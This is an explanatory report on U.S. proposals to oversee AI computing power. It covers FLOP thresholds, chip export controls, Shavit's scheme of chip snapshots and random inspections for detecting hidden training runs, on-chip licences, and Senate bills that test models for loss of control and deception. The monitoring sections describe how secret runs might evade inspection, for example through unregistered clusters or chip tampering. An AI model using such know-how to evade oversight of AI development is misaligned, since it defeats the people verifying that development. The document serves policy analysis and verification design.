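# Congressional proposals to oversee AI computing power, from safety licensing to export controls

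## Computing power, export controls and the path of a bill through Congress

Congress has considered two kinds of law for the computing power behind artificial intelligence (AI). Domestic safety oversight would require developers in the United States to report, test or get permission for powerful AI systems. Export controls restrict sending goods, software or technology to foreign places or users, and for AI they mostly concern advanced chips and China. In 2023 and 2024, researchers urged the government to monitor the largest AI computations and track the chips they need, partly because hardware is easier to count than software. Congress has passed no law overseeing those computations at home, but its bills on chip exports have gone much further.

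People in the field use "compute" to mean both the computing power that trains or runs an AI system and the chips that supply it.

### Training runs and how to size them

A language model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. A training run is the long computation in which the model learns from data. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. The software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The run repeats this process over trillions of tokens.

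Nearly all of the work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs) perform many of these operations at once, which is why the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists them among the chips that supply the speed AI needs. One GPU cannot hold the largest models in its memory, so developers spread the model and the data over thousands of chips. These chips pass partial results to one another throughout the run, so the links between them matter almost as much as the chips.

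The usual measure of a run's size is its total FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. A short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from counting operations. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, for 2 FLOP. Working backward from the error to find how much each parameter contributed takes about twice as many operations, adding 4 FLOP. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) derives the factor this way, and *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits the approximation to a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues.

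Training a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on twenty trillion (2 × 10^13) tokens would take an estimated 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13, or 1.2 × 10^26, FLOP. That is just above 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and in many proposals since. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

The proportions in the example are realistic. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a study of how to divide a fixed compute budget between model size and data, used several methods to estimate the best ratio. One method paired one trillion parameters with 26.5 trillion tokens and 1.59 × 10^26 FLOP. Another gave 94.1 trillion tokens for the same number of parameters, so the best ratio was rather uncertain.

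Nobody trains such a model on a few machines because it would take too long. A single chip performing 10^15 operations a second, roughly the rated speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022, would need 1.2 × 10^11 seconds, or about 3,800 years. Ten thousand of them at full speed would finish in 139 days. Real clusters run well below full speed because chips wait for data and for each other, so finishing that quickly would take even more chips.

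The factor of 6 is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) gives a typical range of 5 to 8. The example comes to exactly 10^26 FLOP with a factor of 5 and 1.6 × 10^26 with a factor of 8. The factor varies partly because the computation needed to relate each token to the others grows with the length of text the model handles at once, and the short formula leaves this out. The variation doesn't matter for a model ten times over the threshold, but for one close to it, the legal duty could depend on the counting method unless the rule specifies one.

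Model design also complicates the count. A "mixture-of-experts" model uses only some of its parameters on any given token, and the convention is to count only those. *UberWeb* (2026) lists one such model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters in total but 13 billion active ones. By this convention, training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give about 4 × 10^25, which is thirty times too high.

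A FLOP count also measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a loose guide to what the model can do. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the 10^26 figure arbitrary and points out that strong models of the time fell short of it. An outside estimate put GPT-4 at 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold but above the European Union's threshold of 10^25. The paper also objects that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls quickly as methods improve. This objection seems sound, because any fixed threshold will let through more capable models each year. A compute threshold still appeals to legislators because a developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance, so the developer and the regulator can both know before a training run starts whether a duty will apply.

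### Export-control law

The legal basis for American controls on civilian technology is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress set up its first comprehensive peacetime system in 1949, but later versions kept lapsing. According to *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021), presidents used emergency powers to keep the controls in force for all but ten months between 1994 and 2018. The 2018 Act has no expiry date. It covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military or similar applications, and AI chips fit that description.

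The definitions in the U.S. Code also cover transactions outside the United States. An export is a shipment out of the United States or the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country. For example, if an American company sells chips to a data centre in Malaysia, shipping them on to China would be a re-export, and selling them to another user in Malaysia would be an in-country transfer. Either may need a licence. Diversion, the problem that the Chip Security Act addresses, means moving a legally exported chip to a place or user for which the government did not approve it.

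The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system. It keeps a list of controlled items and a separate Entity List of foreign organisations that face extra licence requirements. Whether a seller needs an export licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use. According to Fergusson and colleagues, BIS has nine days to decide an application, send it to other agencies or take another first step. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application. A reviewing agency has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and if it doesn't respond, it is treated as having no objection. Disputes go up through three levels of interagency committee and can reach the president.

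Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation of export controls carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Penalties* lists the maximum civil fine, as of January 2025, as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a large chip order, the greater amount is twice the transaction value. BIS can also bar a company from exporting.

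The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can demand records and check on goods after shipment, but abroad it needs the host government's cooperation. The Congressional Research Service reports that BIS has had trouble inspecting licensed users in China.

### The October 2022 chip controls

On October 7, 2022, BIS used the 2018 Act to announce broad controls on AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China, without needing a new vote in Congress. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) created a category, 3A090, for high-performance chips and another, 4A090, for computers containing them. From October 21, anyone exporting or re-exporting either to China, or transferring them within the country, needed a licence. BIS would review most applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it would refuse them by default. The rule also covered some chips from foreign factories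 that relied on American technology.

The agency cited concerns about Chinese nuclear and missile design, military decision-making and mass surveillance, but not the risk that an AI developer anywhere might lose control of its own system.

BIS used a technical threshold to decide which chips the controls covered. According to the law firm Covington (2022), a chip had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. It also had to meet a minimum processing speed. Nvidia responded by making versions of its controlled A100 and H100 chips for China, the A800 and H800, with the main link cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS rewrote the test around total processing performance and performance density, which covered the modified chips, and Nvidia designed new ones.

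An American company that buys ten thousand chips and trains a model in Texas needs no export licence for the run, however large. The table compares the two kinds of rule.

| | Domestic safety oversight | Export control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is regulated | Developers of powerful AI systems in the United States | Sellers, shippers and users of controlled items, including some abroad |
| What triggers the rule | Often a training run above a compute threshold such as 10^26 FLOP | An export, re-export or in-country transfer of a controlled item, or a forbidden user or use |
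| What the government learns | Depending on the proposal, the size of the run, test results and safety measures | The item, the buyer and the stated use, plus whatever later checks turn up |
| What the penalty is | Differs by bill; Congress has enacted none | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations; civil fines; loss of export rights |

### How a bill moves, and who can stop it

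BIS can tighten or loosen chip controls on its own authority. Members of Congress need a statute if they want to bind the agency or impose lasting duties on domestic developers.

A member of the House or Senate introduces a bill, and the chamber's leaders send it to the committee responsible for the subject. The committee may hold hearings, amend the text and vote to send it to the full chamber. Most bills never leave committee. In the House, leaders can bring an uncontroversial bill to the floor under a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds vote; other bills usually get their terms of debate from the Rules Committee and pass by simple majority. The Senate can pass a bill quickly if no senator objects. Otherwise, ending debate generally takes 60 votes. The second chamber must then approve the same text. The bill becomes law if the president signs it or if two-thirds of each chamber votes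 to override a veto. A bill not enacted by the end of the two-year Congress must be reintroduced.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee have jurisdiction over export controls. The seemingly odd Senate arrangement dates back to at least 1949, when a forerunner of the Banking Committee reported that year's export control law and the stated purposes of export control included protecting the domestic economy. In *Export Control Loopholes*, McGuire (2025), a former White House and State Department official, testified on chipmaking tools before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee.

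No single committee has comparable jurisdiction over AI safety. The Senate Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee have handled bills on AI testing and standards because they oversee the federal standards agency. A Senate Judiciary subcommittee held some of the best-known hearings on AI risk in 2023, and the House Energy and Commerce Committee has a claim to jurisdiction through its authority over interstate commerce. A sponsor of a domestic oversight bill may therefore need the support of several committee chairs.

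A sponsor whose bill might never get floor time on a crowded calendar can try to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, notes that Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. Once the sponsor's bill is attached, opponents have to vote against the whole defence bill to stop it, and a president who dislikes the addition has to veto the entire bill.

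The additions can have little to do with defence. The December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes a water resources act and a forestry act. The version the House passed in July included an elections bill, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the NDAA for fiscal 2019, according to Steptoe's *We Finally Have An Export Control Statute*.

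Even when a bill is attached to another, negotiators by custom seek agreement from the chairs of the committees whose subjects it touches. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export-control measures aimed at China to the NDAA. The measures still lacked the backing of Tim Scott, the Republican chair of Senate Banking, who first signalled support on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal wrote that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the measures and that Scott's approval was the last one needed.

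## What researchers proposed: monitoring and licensing large training runs

The researchers who wrote about compute in 2023 and 2024 were worried about chips going to China. They also wanted governments to know who was training the most powerful models, at home as well as abroad, and to have some way to stop a training run that looked dangerous.

### Why researchers chose compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest version of the argument. Its nineteen authors include staff of OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (a research institute) and several universities. The paper begins with the technical inputs to an AI model, which are data, algorithms and compute. Data, algorithms and finished models are hard to control because anyone with a copy can make another. Chips are easier to control because they are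 physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in.

Sastry and colleagues identify four properties of compute. It is detectable, since a large training run often needs thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that uses a great deal of power. It is excludable, because a seller can keep chips from a particular user. It is quantifiable, because people can count chips and the operations they perform. Finally, its supply is concentrated. A handful of companies dominate the design and fabrication of the most advanced chips and the production of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has only a few places to watch.

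The paper then describes three uses for compute. The first is visibility. A government could require developers and cloud companies to report large training runs, an idea related to the later proposals for know-your-customer checks. Countries could also keep an international register of AI chips. The second is allocation, which means steering compute towards some projects and away from others. A government might, for example, subsidise beneficial research or try to change the overall pace of AI progress. The third is enforcement. Manufacturers could limit how many chips a customer can link together, making it hard to build a cluster big enough for a forbidden run. Another option is multiparty control, under which a risky run could start only if several parties agreed.

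The authors disagreed about which of these mechanisms would be desirable, and wrote that some were ready for trials while others still needed fundamental research. The dangers they listed included threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and too much power in the hands of whoever controls the chips. They recommended leaving small-scale computing alone and using compute controls only for risks serious enough to justify acting in advance.

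Their claim that compute is easy to measure, report and verify seems too optimistic about verification. A company can easily report a number, but proving to a suspicious inspector that the number is true requires an elaborate system, as the most detailed monitoring scheme shows.

### Licensing the training or release of frontier models

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, July 2023) set out the case for licensing. Its 24 authors included employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. The paper defined "frontier AI" as highly capable general-purpose models that could be dangerous enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert design a biological weapon or by evading human control.

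Researchers gave three reasons why ordinary product regulation would struggle with large AI models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably prevent misuse. Models also spread quickly because people can copy or steal them.

Anderljung and colleagues wanted the government to develop safety standards, require developers to register and report their work, and make sure developers complied. To enforce compliance, the researchers considered a supervisory authority with the power to penalise developers. They also considered licensing the release of frontier models, and possibly their development.

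Under a release licence, a developer would test the finished model for dangerous capabilities and for how well people could control it, and outside experts would examine it too. The results would determine whether the developer could release the model freely, only with safeguards, or not at all. If new information emerged afterwards, the developer would have to repeat the assessment.

A regulator would grant or refuse a training licence before the model existed. That matters if the dangers include theft of the model or an accident inside the company, since a release licence would come too late to prevent either. But the regulator would have much less information, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained. The decision would have to be based on the developer's plans and security and the expected size of the run.

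Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules for models that could be dangerous, including models nobody had tested yet, so they suggested that regulators might start with models trained on more than some very large amount of compute. They admitted that their definition was not precise enough for a law, and that good data and new algorithms could also produce leading models.

### Shavit's scheme for checking what a company trained

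A training licence is of little use if a developer can train in secret. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, proposed a way to detect secret training. The title refers to a DeepMind language model. Shavit assumed that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. The scheme had to detect violations by governments as well as companies, and protect the developer's data and models.

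It works through the chips, the data centre and the supply chain.

Each chip would run special firmware, the low-level software built into a device. At random moments, the firmware would briefly pause the chip and copy the part of the model held in its memory. Shavit calls this copy a weight snapshot ("weights" are a model's parameters). The timing would be random so that a developer couldn't swap in a harmless model just beforehand. The firmware would then compute a hash of the snapshot, a short string of digits that would change if the snapshot were altered. The developer would keep the snapshot, and the chip or a trusted server would keep the hash, so an inspector could later check that the developer had handed over the right snapshot.

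A snapshot of part of a model is a list of numbers that doesn't show how the model was trained. The developer would therefore have to keep a training transcript containing the data, the settings and copies of the model saved during the run. Repeating the recorded training should produce almost exactly the numbers in the snapshot. Shavit thinks it plausible that inventing a false transcript that led to the same numbers would be very hard. If so, the developer would have to disclose the real run to account for even one genuine snapshot, and the inspector could then calculate the run's total FLOP and check it against the rules.

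Inspectors would also visit a random sample of chips or have them sent to a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number to confirm that the owner hadn't sold it, then read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. Remote reporting alone would not be enough, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security. Most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could see.

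Shavit compared the arrangement to nuclear safeguards. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks how countries use centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Similarly, the same chips can train a harmless model or a dangerous one.

Shavit wrote that if the American and Chinese governments could agree on permitted uses for the chips covered by the October 2022 export controls, and verify those uses, they might be able to prevent or reverse such restrictions. Monitoring would have been an alternative to denying China the chips altogether.

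Shavit left several problems unsolved. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use without the necessary security features. The same chips run climate models and other scientific programs, and no simple test can distinguish these programs from AI training, so some chips would need an exemption. Shavit described his proposal as a design with a list of open research questions.

### How many chips inspectors would have to check

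Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Suppose that a share *f* of a company's chips took part in a hidden run, and that an inspector picks chips at random. Each pick misses the run with probability 1 − *f*. If the company has many more chips than the inspector examines, all *k* picks miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*k*. The chance of finding at least one chip from the run is therefore:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

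If 1% of the chips took part, 100 inspections would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of finding at least one of them. The next table shows how many inspections it takes to have a higher chance.

| Share of chips in the hidden run | Inspections for a 90% chance | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Cutting the share to a tenth takes about ten times as much work, while raising the chance of detection from 90% to 99% only doubles the work.

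Shavit applied the same reasoning to training runs of different sizes, including one of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the usual American compute threshold. Spread over a year, that run would occupy about 4,030 chips with the speed of an H100. If a company had 100,000 such chips, the run would use 4.03% of them, and the simple formula gives 56 inspections for a 90% chance of detection. Shavit's figure is slightly higher, at 60 a year, because a chip is useful as evidence only if it has saved a snapshot. He assumed one snapshot every ten days on average, which leaves about 5% of chips with none in a given month.

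Using fewer chips for longer barely helps a developer hide a large training run, because inspectors then have more chances to pick each chip.

The scheme is practical only for very large runs, which is also why Shavit could promise to leave personal computers alone. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took only about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which ten H100s could supply in a year. Finding one of those ten among 100,000 chips would take about 24,300 inspections a year.

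A run that stops at the legal limit breaks no rule, so a snapshot from before that point does not prove a violation. Shavit guarantees the stated chance of detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. A regulator that wanted to catch every run above 10^26 FLOP would have to set the system to look for runs half that size.

He also estimated that worldwide monitoring of ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 samples a year to catch training runs of around 10^25 FLOP. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. The comparison makes the idea look affordable, but it leaves out the cost of building the hardware and the work of negotiating access to other countries' data centres.

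### Registries and controls built into chips

Random sampling works only if the inspector has a complete list of chips. Chips missing from the list can't be sampled, so a company with a secret cluster would pass every inspection. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on tracking chips from the factory onwards. A registry would record each chip's serial number and owner, and inspectors would confirm that the owner still had it. Starting the registry is fairly easy because few companies make the chips, but keeping it accurate as chips are resold is harder.

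*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed building security features into AI chips so that the chips themselves could enforce the rules. In one version, each chip would need its own licence, separate from a licence to train, release or export. A government or international regulator would issue the chip licence and renew it periodically, Knight (2024) explained in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay*. If the regulator refused to renew it, the owner could no longer use the chip for AI training. Tim Fist, one of the report's three authors, told Knight that the rules could also block the release of a model until it had passed a safety test.

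A chip licence could be used to stop a training run, whereas Shavit's logs would only help detect a violation afterwards. That makes licences more powerful but also easier to abuse. Whoever issued them could shut down a competitor or another country's data centres, and an attacker who broke into the licensing system might do the same. Sastry and colleagues asked for procedural safeguards to guard against this sort of concentration of power.

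The CNAS report also addressed export controls, calling them a "lackluster" solution on their own. It argued that to work, they had to be so broad that they would hurt American chip firms and encourage foreign buyers to look elsewhere. On-chip mechanisms might allow narrower controls. The Chip Security Act proposed a modest version of this idea. It would check where a chip is, which requires much less of the hardware than checking what the chip is doing.

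The report's first steps were also modest. According to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Secure, Governable Chips* summary, they included a White House order creating an interagency group led by NIST, the federal standards institute, and Commerce Department commercial incentives for chip companies to improve security. Some of these incentives would be advance market commitments, in which a buyer promises to purchase a product before it exists. Neither step required Congress to license training.

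### What witnesses asked senators for in 2023

The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law heard a simpler version of these ideas at two hearings on rules for AI, on May 16 and July 25, 2023.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, testified in May. He asked for a safety review before any wide release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and for an agency that could monitor AI products and recall them. Neither request depended on how much compute a developer had used.

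Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared beside Marcus and went further on licensing. He wanted a new agency that would license AI efforts above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes his support for "pre-deployment risk assessments" and for licensing requirements like those in other high-risk industries. Asked where to set the threshold, Altman told senators that one based on compute would be the easiest to apply but would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. He also suggested that American power over companies in the chip supply chain could help the United States set international standards.

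Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, lists the July witnesses as Bengio, Russell and Amodei. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner at the University of Montreal and later a co-author of Sastry and colleagues' paper, was the most specific about compute. Bengio (2023), in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, asked for a registration requirement for advanced AI systems trained with more than a specified amount of compute and, separately, for licences for the companies and people with access to highly capable systems. He also wanted only licence holders to have access to the source code and trained versions of the most advanced models.

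Bengio tied registration to compute and licences to access, so a developer could have to register a training run without needing permission to start it. Elsewhere he proposed documenting the safety analysis before training and banning the development of systems with dangerous capabilities. He linked to both *Frontier AI Regulation* and Shavit's paper, but wrote nothing about chip exports or China. His main international proposal was a treaty and a UN agency modelled on the IAEA.

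Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, focused on what a system must not do. His written statement, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (Russell, 2023), called for basic safety requirements and the removal from the market of any system that violated them. That rule would apply to small and large models alike. He also stressed that people can look at a large language model's billions of parameters without understanding how it works. This opacity makes his requirements hard to test, which is one reason others preferred to regulate something countable, such as FLOP.

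Among the witnesses, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put chips first. In July 2023 he asked the United States to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the models on companies' servers, so it could keep its lead and keep the technology from bad actors. He then asked for mandatory testing and auditing of powerful new models before release, and for money for NIST to develop better tests. He was therefore asking for both domestic safety oversight and a secure chip supply well before Congress took up the Chip Security Act.

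Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, with guarantees of security before companies deployed their models. Witnesses who supported licensing differed on what should require a licence. Some wanted one for releasing a model, Bengio wanted one for having access to a model, and very few spoke of a licence to begin a training run. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the subcommittee, had to choose among these options when they wrote their framework that September.

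### Do compute thresholds go out of date?

Altman's warning about more efficient algorithms became the main technical objection to compute thresholds. Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, developed this objection in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that smaller models often outperform larger ones from a year or two earlier.

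Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended thresholds on narrower grounds, calling them "one tool among many" and not sufficient for regulation. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) summarises their argument: a threshold works as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and other tests then establish whether those models are dangerous. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to study "effective compute", which adjusts the raw FLOP count for better algorithms. If methods became twice as efficient, the same number of FLOP would count double.

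The filter argument works well for a harmless model that crosses the threshold, because the developer only has to do some paperwork and testing. Even that could become a burden as large runs get more common. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast that 81 models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 165 would exceed 10^25. But the argument doesn't help with a dangerous model that stays below the threshold, because the filter doesn't trigger testing for it.

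How often that happens depends on how fast algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of about threefold a year, meaning that developers need a third as much compute each year to reach the same performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which puts many tests of AI models on a single scale, estimates about sixfold a year. A model that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need only 10^25 in about 25 months at the threefold rate, or in about 15 months at the sixfold rate. Both figures are averages, and progress may be uneven.

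Developers can also improve a model after training by giving it more compute each time someone uses it. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that this could make a model trained below a compute threshold as capable as models trained above it. A rule that counted both kinds of compute would have to depend on how people used the model, which a regulator can't know in advance.

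In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had advanced the frontier. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' training compute, forecasts of how many models will cross a threshold may be too high.

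This strongly supports Hooker's objection, at least against the 10^26 figure, because a law that used that threshold alone would have missed some of the best models of 2026. "Most" allows for exceptions, though, and a commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic's strongest models were above the threshold.

Anthropic still supports thresholds. McCandlish said the company had described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California AI law, and had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. He expected the lower figure to bring more Claude models under regulation. But by the estimates above, a tenfold cut makes up for only one or two years of progress, so the threshold would need regular revision. Lowering it would also make monitoring more expensive. In Shavit's example of a company with 100,000 chips,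 a run of about 10^26 FLOP requires 60 inspections a year, while one of about 10^25 requires 771.

Some newer proposals use measures other than computing power. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss even if the FLOP count stays the same, so this measure is less likely to go out of date for the reason Hooker gave. Kaplan supported sharing such data but warned of drawbacks, including that loss does not reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

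Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, also used compute as the measure, but counted all of a company's computing work instead of single training runs. Each company would log the chip time and purpose of every job in a database, and auditors would check the entries. In their illustration, a company slowing its progress would cut research on new capabilities from 66% of its compute to 20%. They thought thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat.

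## Senate plans to license the largest AI models, 2023 to 2026

Two groups of senators tried to turn the licensing ideas of 2023 into law, but neither of the resulting bills has come to a vote. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, first planned to license AI companies and ended with a bill that would require them to undergo government testing. Mitt Romney, a Republican, and three colleagues first planned to license the release of very large models. Their eventual bill would let the government forbid a release.

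Existing law would have let agencies do only part of what the Senate plans proposed. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, considers several older statutes that might help, including the Defense Production Act. It concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing frontier models would "almost certainly require new legislation".

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework of September 2023

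The *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) runs to about 500 words in the unofficial copy kept by AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals. Licensing is the first of its five parts. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or if their models were used for high-risk purposes such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting harmful incidents.

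The oversight body could audit companies that applied for a licence. It would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested giving state attorneys general the same enforcement powers. It would also report on the economic effects of AI, including lost jobs, and keep a public database of models and incidents.

The licence belongs to the company. The text doesn't define "sophisticated" or specify whether the company would need the licence before training a model or only before releasing it. Bengio had asked the same subcommittee for registration above a set amount of compute, but the senators included no compute threshold and no monitoring of chips or training runs. They took up the simpler request from Altman and others for an agency that licenses developers and requires tests before release.

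*Senator Blumenthal Week In Review* (2023), published by the senator's office, links the framework to that testimony. It notes that the announcement followed several subcommittee hearings with witnesses from industry and universities, including OpenAI, but doesn't trace any clause to a particular witness. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework also resembled testimony by its executive director, who had told the House Science Committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new agency to license AI software.

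Under a separate part of the framework, Congress would use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit transfers of advanced models, hardware and related equipment to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries that commit gross human rights violations. Domestic licensing and chip export limits therefore started out in the same document, written by the same two senators. The text did not make either depend on the other, so Congress could easily take up the export part alone.

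Although no committee had to consider the framework, because it wasn't a bill, Blumenthal's subcommittee held a hearing on it on September 12, 2023. The witnesses were Microsoft's president, Nvidia's chief scientist and a law professor. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," Blumenthal told them, according to *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal. He hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal ready by the end of that year, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The two senators' bill on advanced models came almost two years after that target.

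### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on September 29, 2025. The bill gives the Department of Energy 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, but it does not create an independent licensing body.

The act covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. GPT-4, which the 2023 framework used as an example, would probably fall well below that threshold. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has also put most of the company's 2026 models below it. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it, which would be nearly as hard as passing a new law.

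A covered developer would have to take part in the programme and give the department whatever it needed for the tests, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. No developer could deploy a covered system without meeting both requirements. "Deploy" means giving anyone outside the company access, whether by selling the system or by publishing it for free download. The fine for a violation would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

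The department would then test the system for what the act calls adverse AI incidents. These include loss of control, use as a weapon by a foreign adversary, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior", meaning that the system deceives its designers or operators. They also include serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. Testers would try to get around a model's safeguards as a skilled attacker would. The developer would receive a formal report on the risks they found.

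The act does not let the department block a release because of what the report contains. A developer that cooperated fully could put its model on sale immediately, even if the model did badly on every test. The act is therefore closer to compulsory inspection than to the release licence that Anderljung and colleagues described.

It is unclear when the duties begin. The definition of a developer includes anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", which suggests that a company would have to join the programme before training. But a covered system is defined as one that "was trained" above the threshold, and no such system exists yet during a run. The Energy Department or a court would have to settle this.

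The act leaves licensing to a later proposal by the department. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommended standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements. The plan would also outline "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware, computing resources and cloud use, close to what Shavit and the compute paper described. It would have to account for improvements in algorithms. If the programme took its full 90 days to start, officials would have about 270 days of testing before the first plan was due. They would update the plan every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

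If artificial superintelligence seemed likely, the department would have to propose ways to prevent or manage it, "including potential nationalization", a surprising option for a bill with a Republican sponsor.

The bill drew support from advocates of AI regulation, including MacKenzie, whose *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* stressed its testing for weaponisation and loss of control. Chemical Facility Security News, a blog on chemical security, was more sceptical. Its *Review* (2025) called the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" that would turn into active regulation, and noted that it provided no new money. The lack of money is a practical problem because classified testing of the largest models needs expensive staff and a great deal of compute.

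The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. In June 2026 a bill tracker, LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, still listed that referral as the latest action, with no hearing, markup or vote. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

### The Romney group's framework of April 2024

Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that addressed a narrower list of dangers and came closer to the researchers' proposals on compute. They set it out in an April 16, 2024, letter to Chuck Schumer and the three other senators leading the Senate's work on AI. The letter covers four "extreme risks": biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

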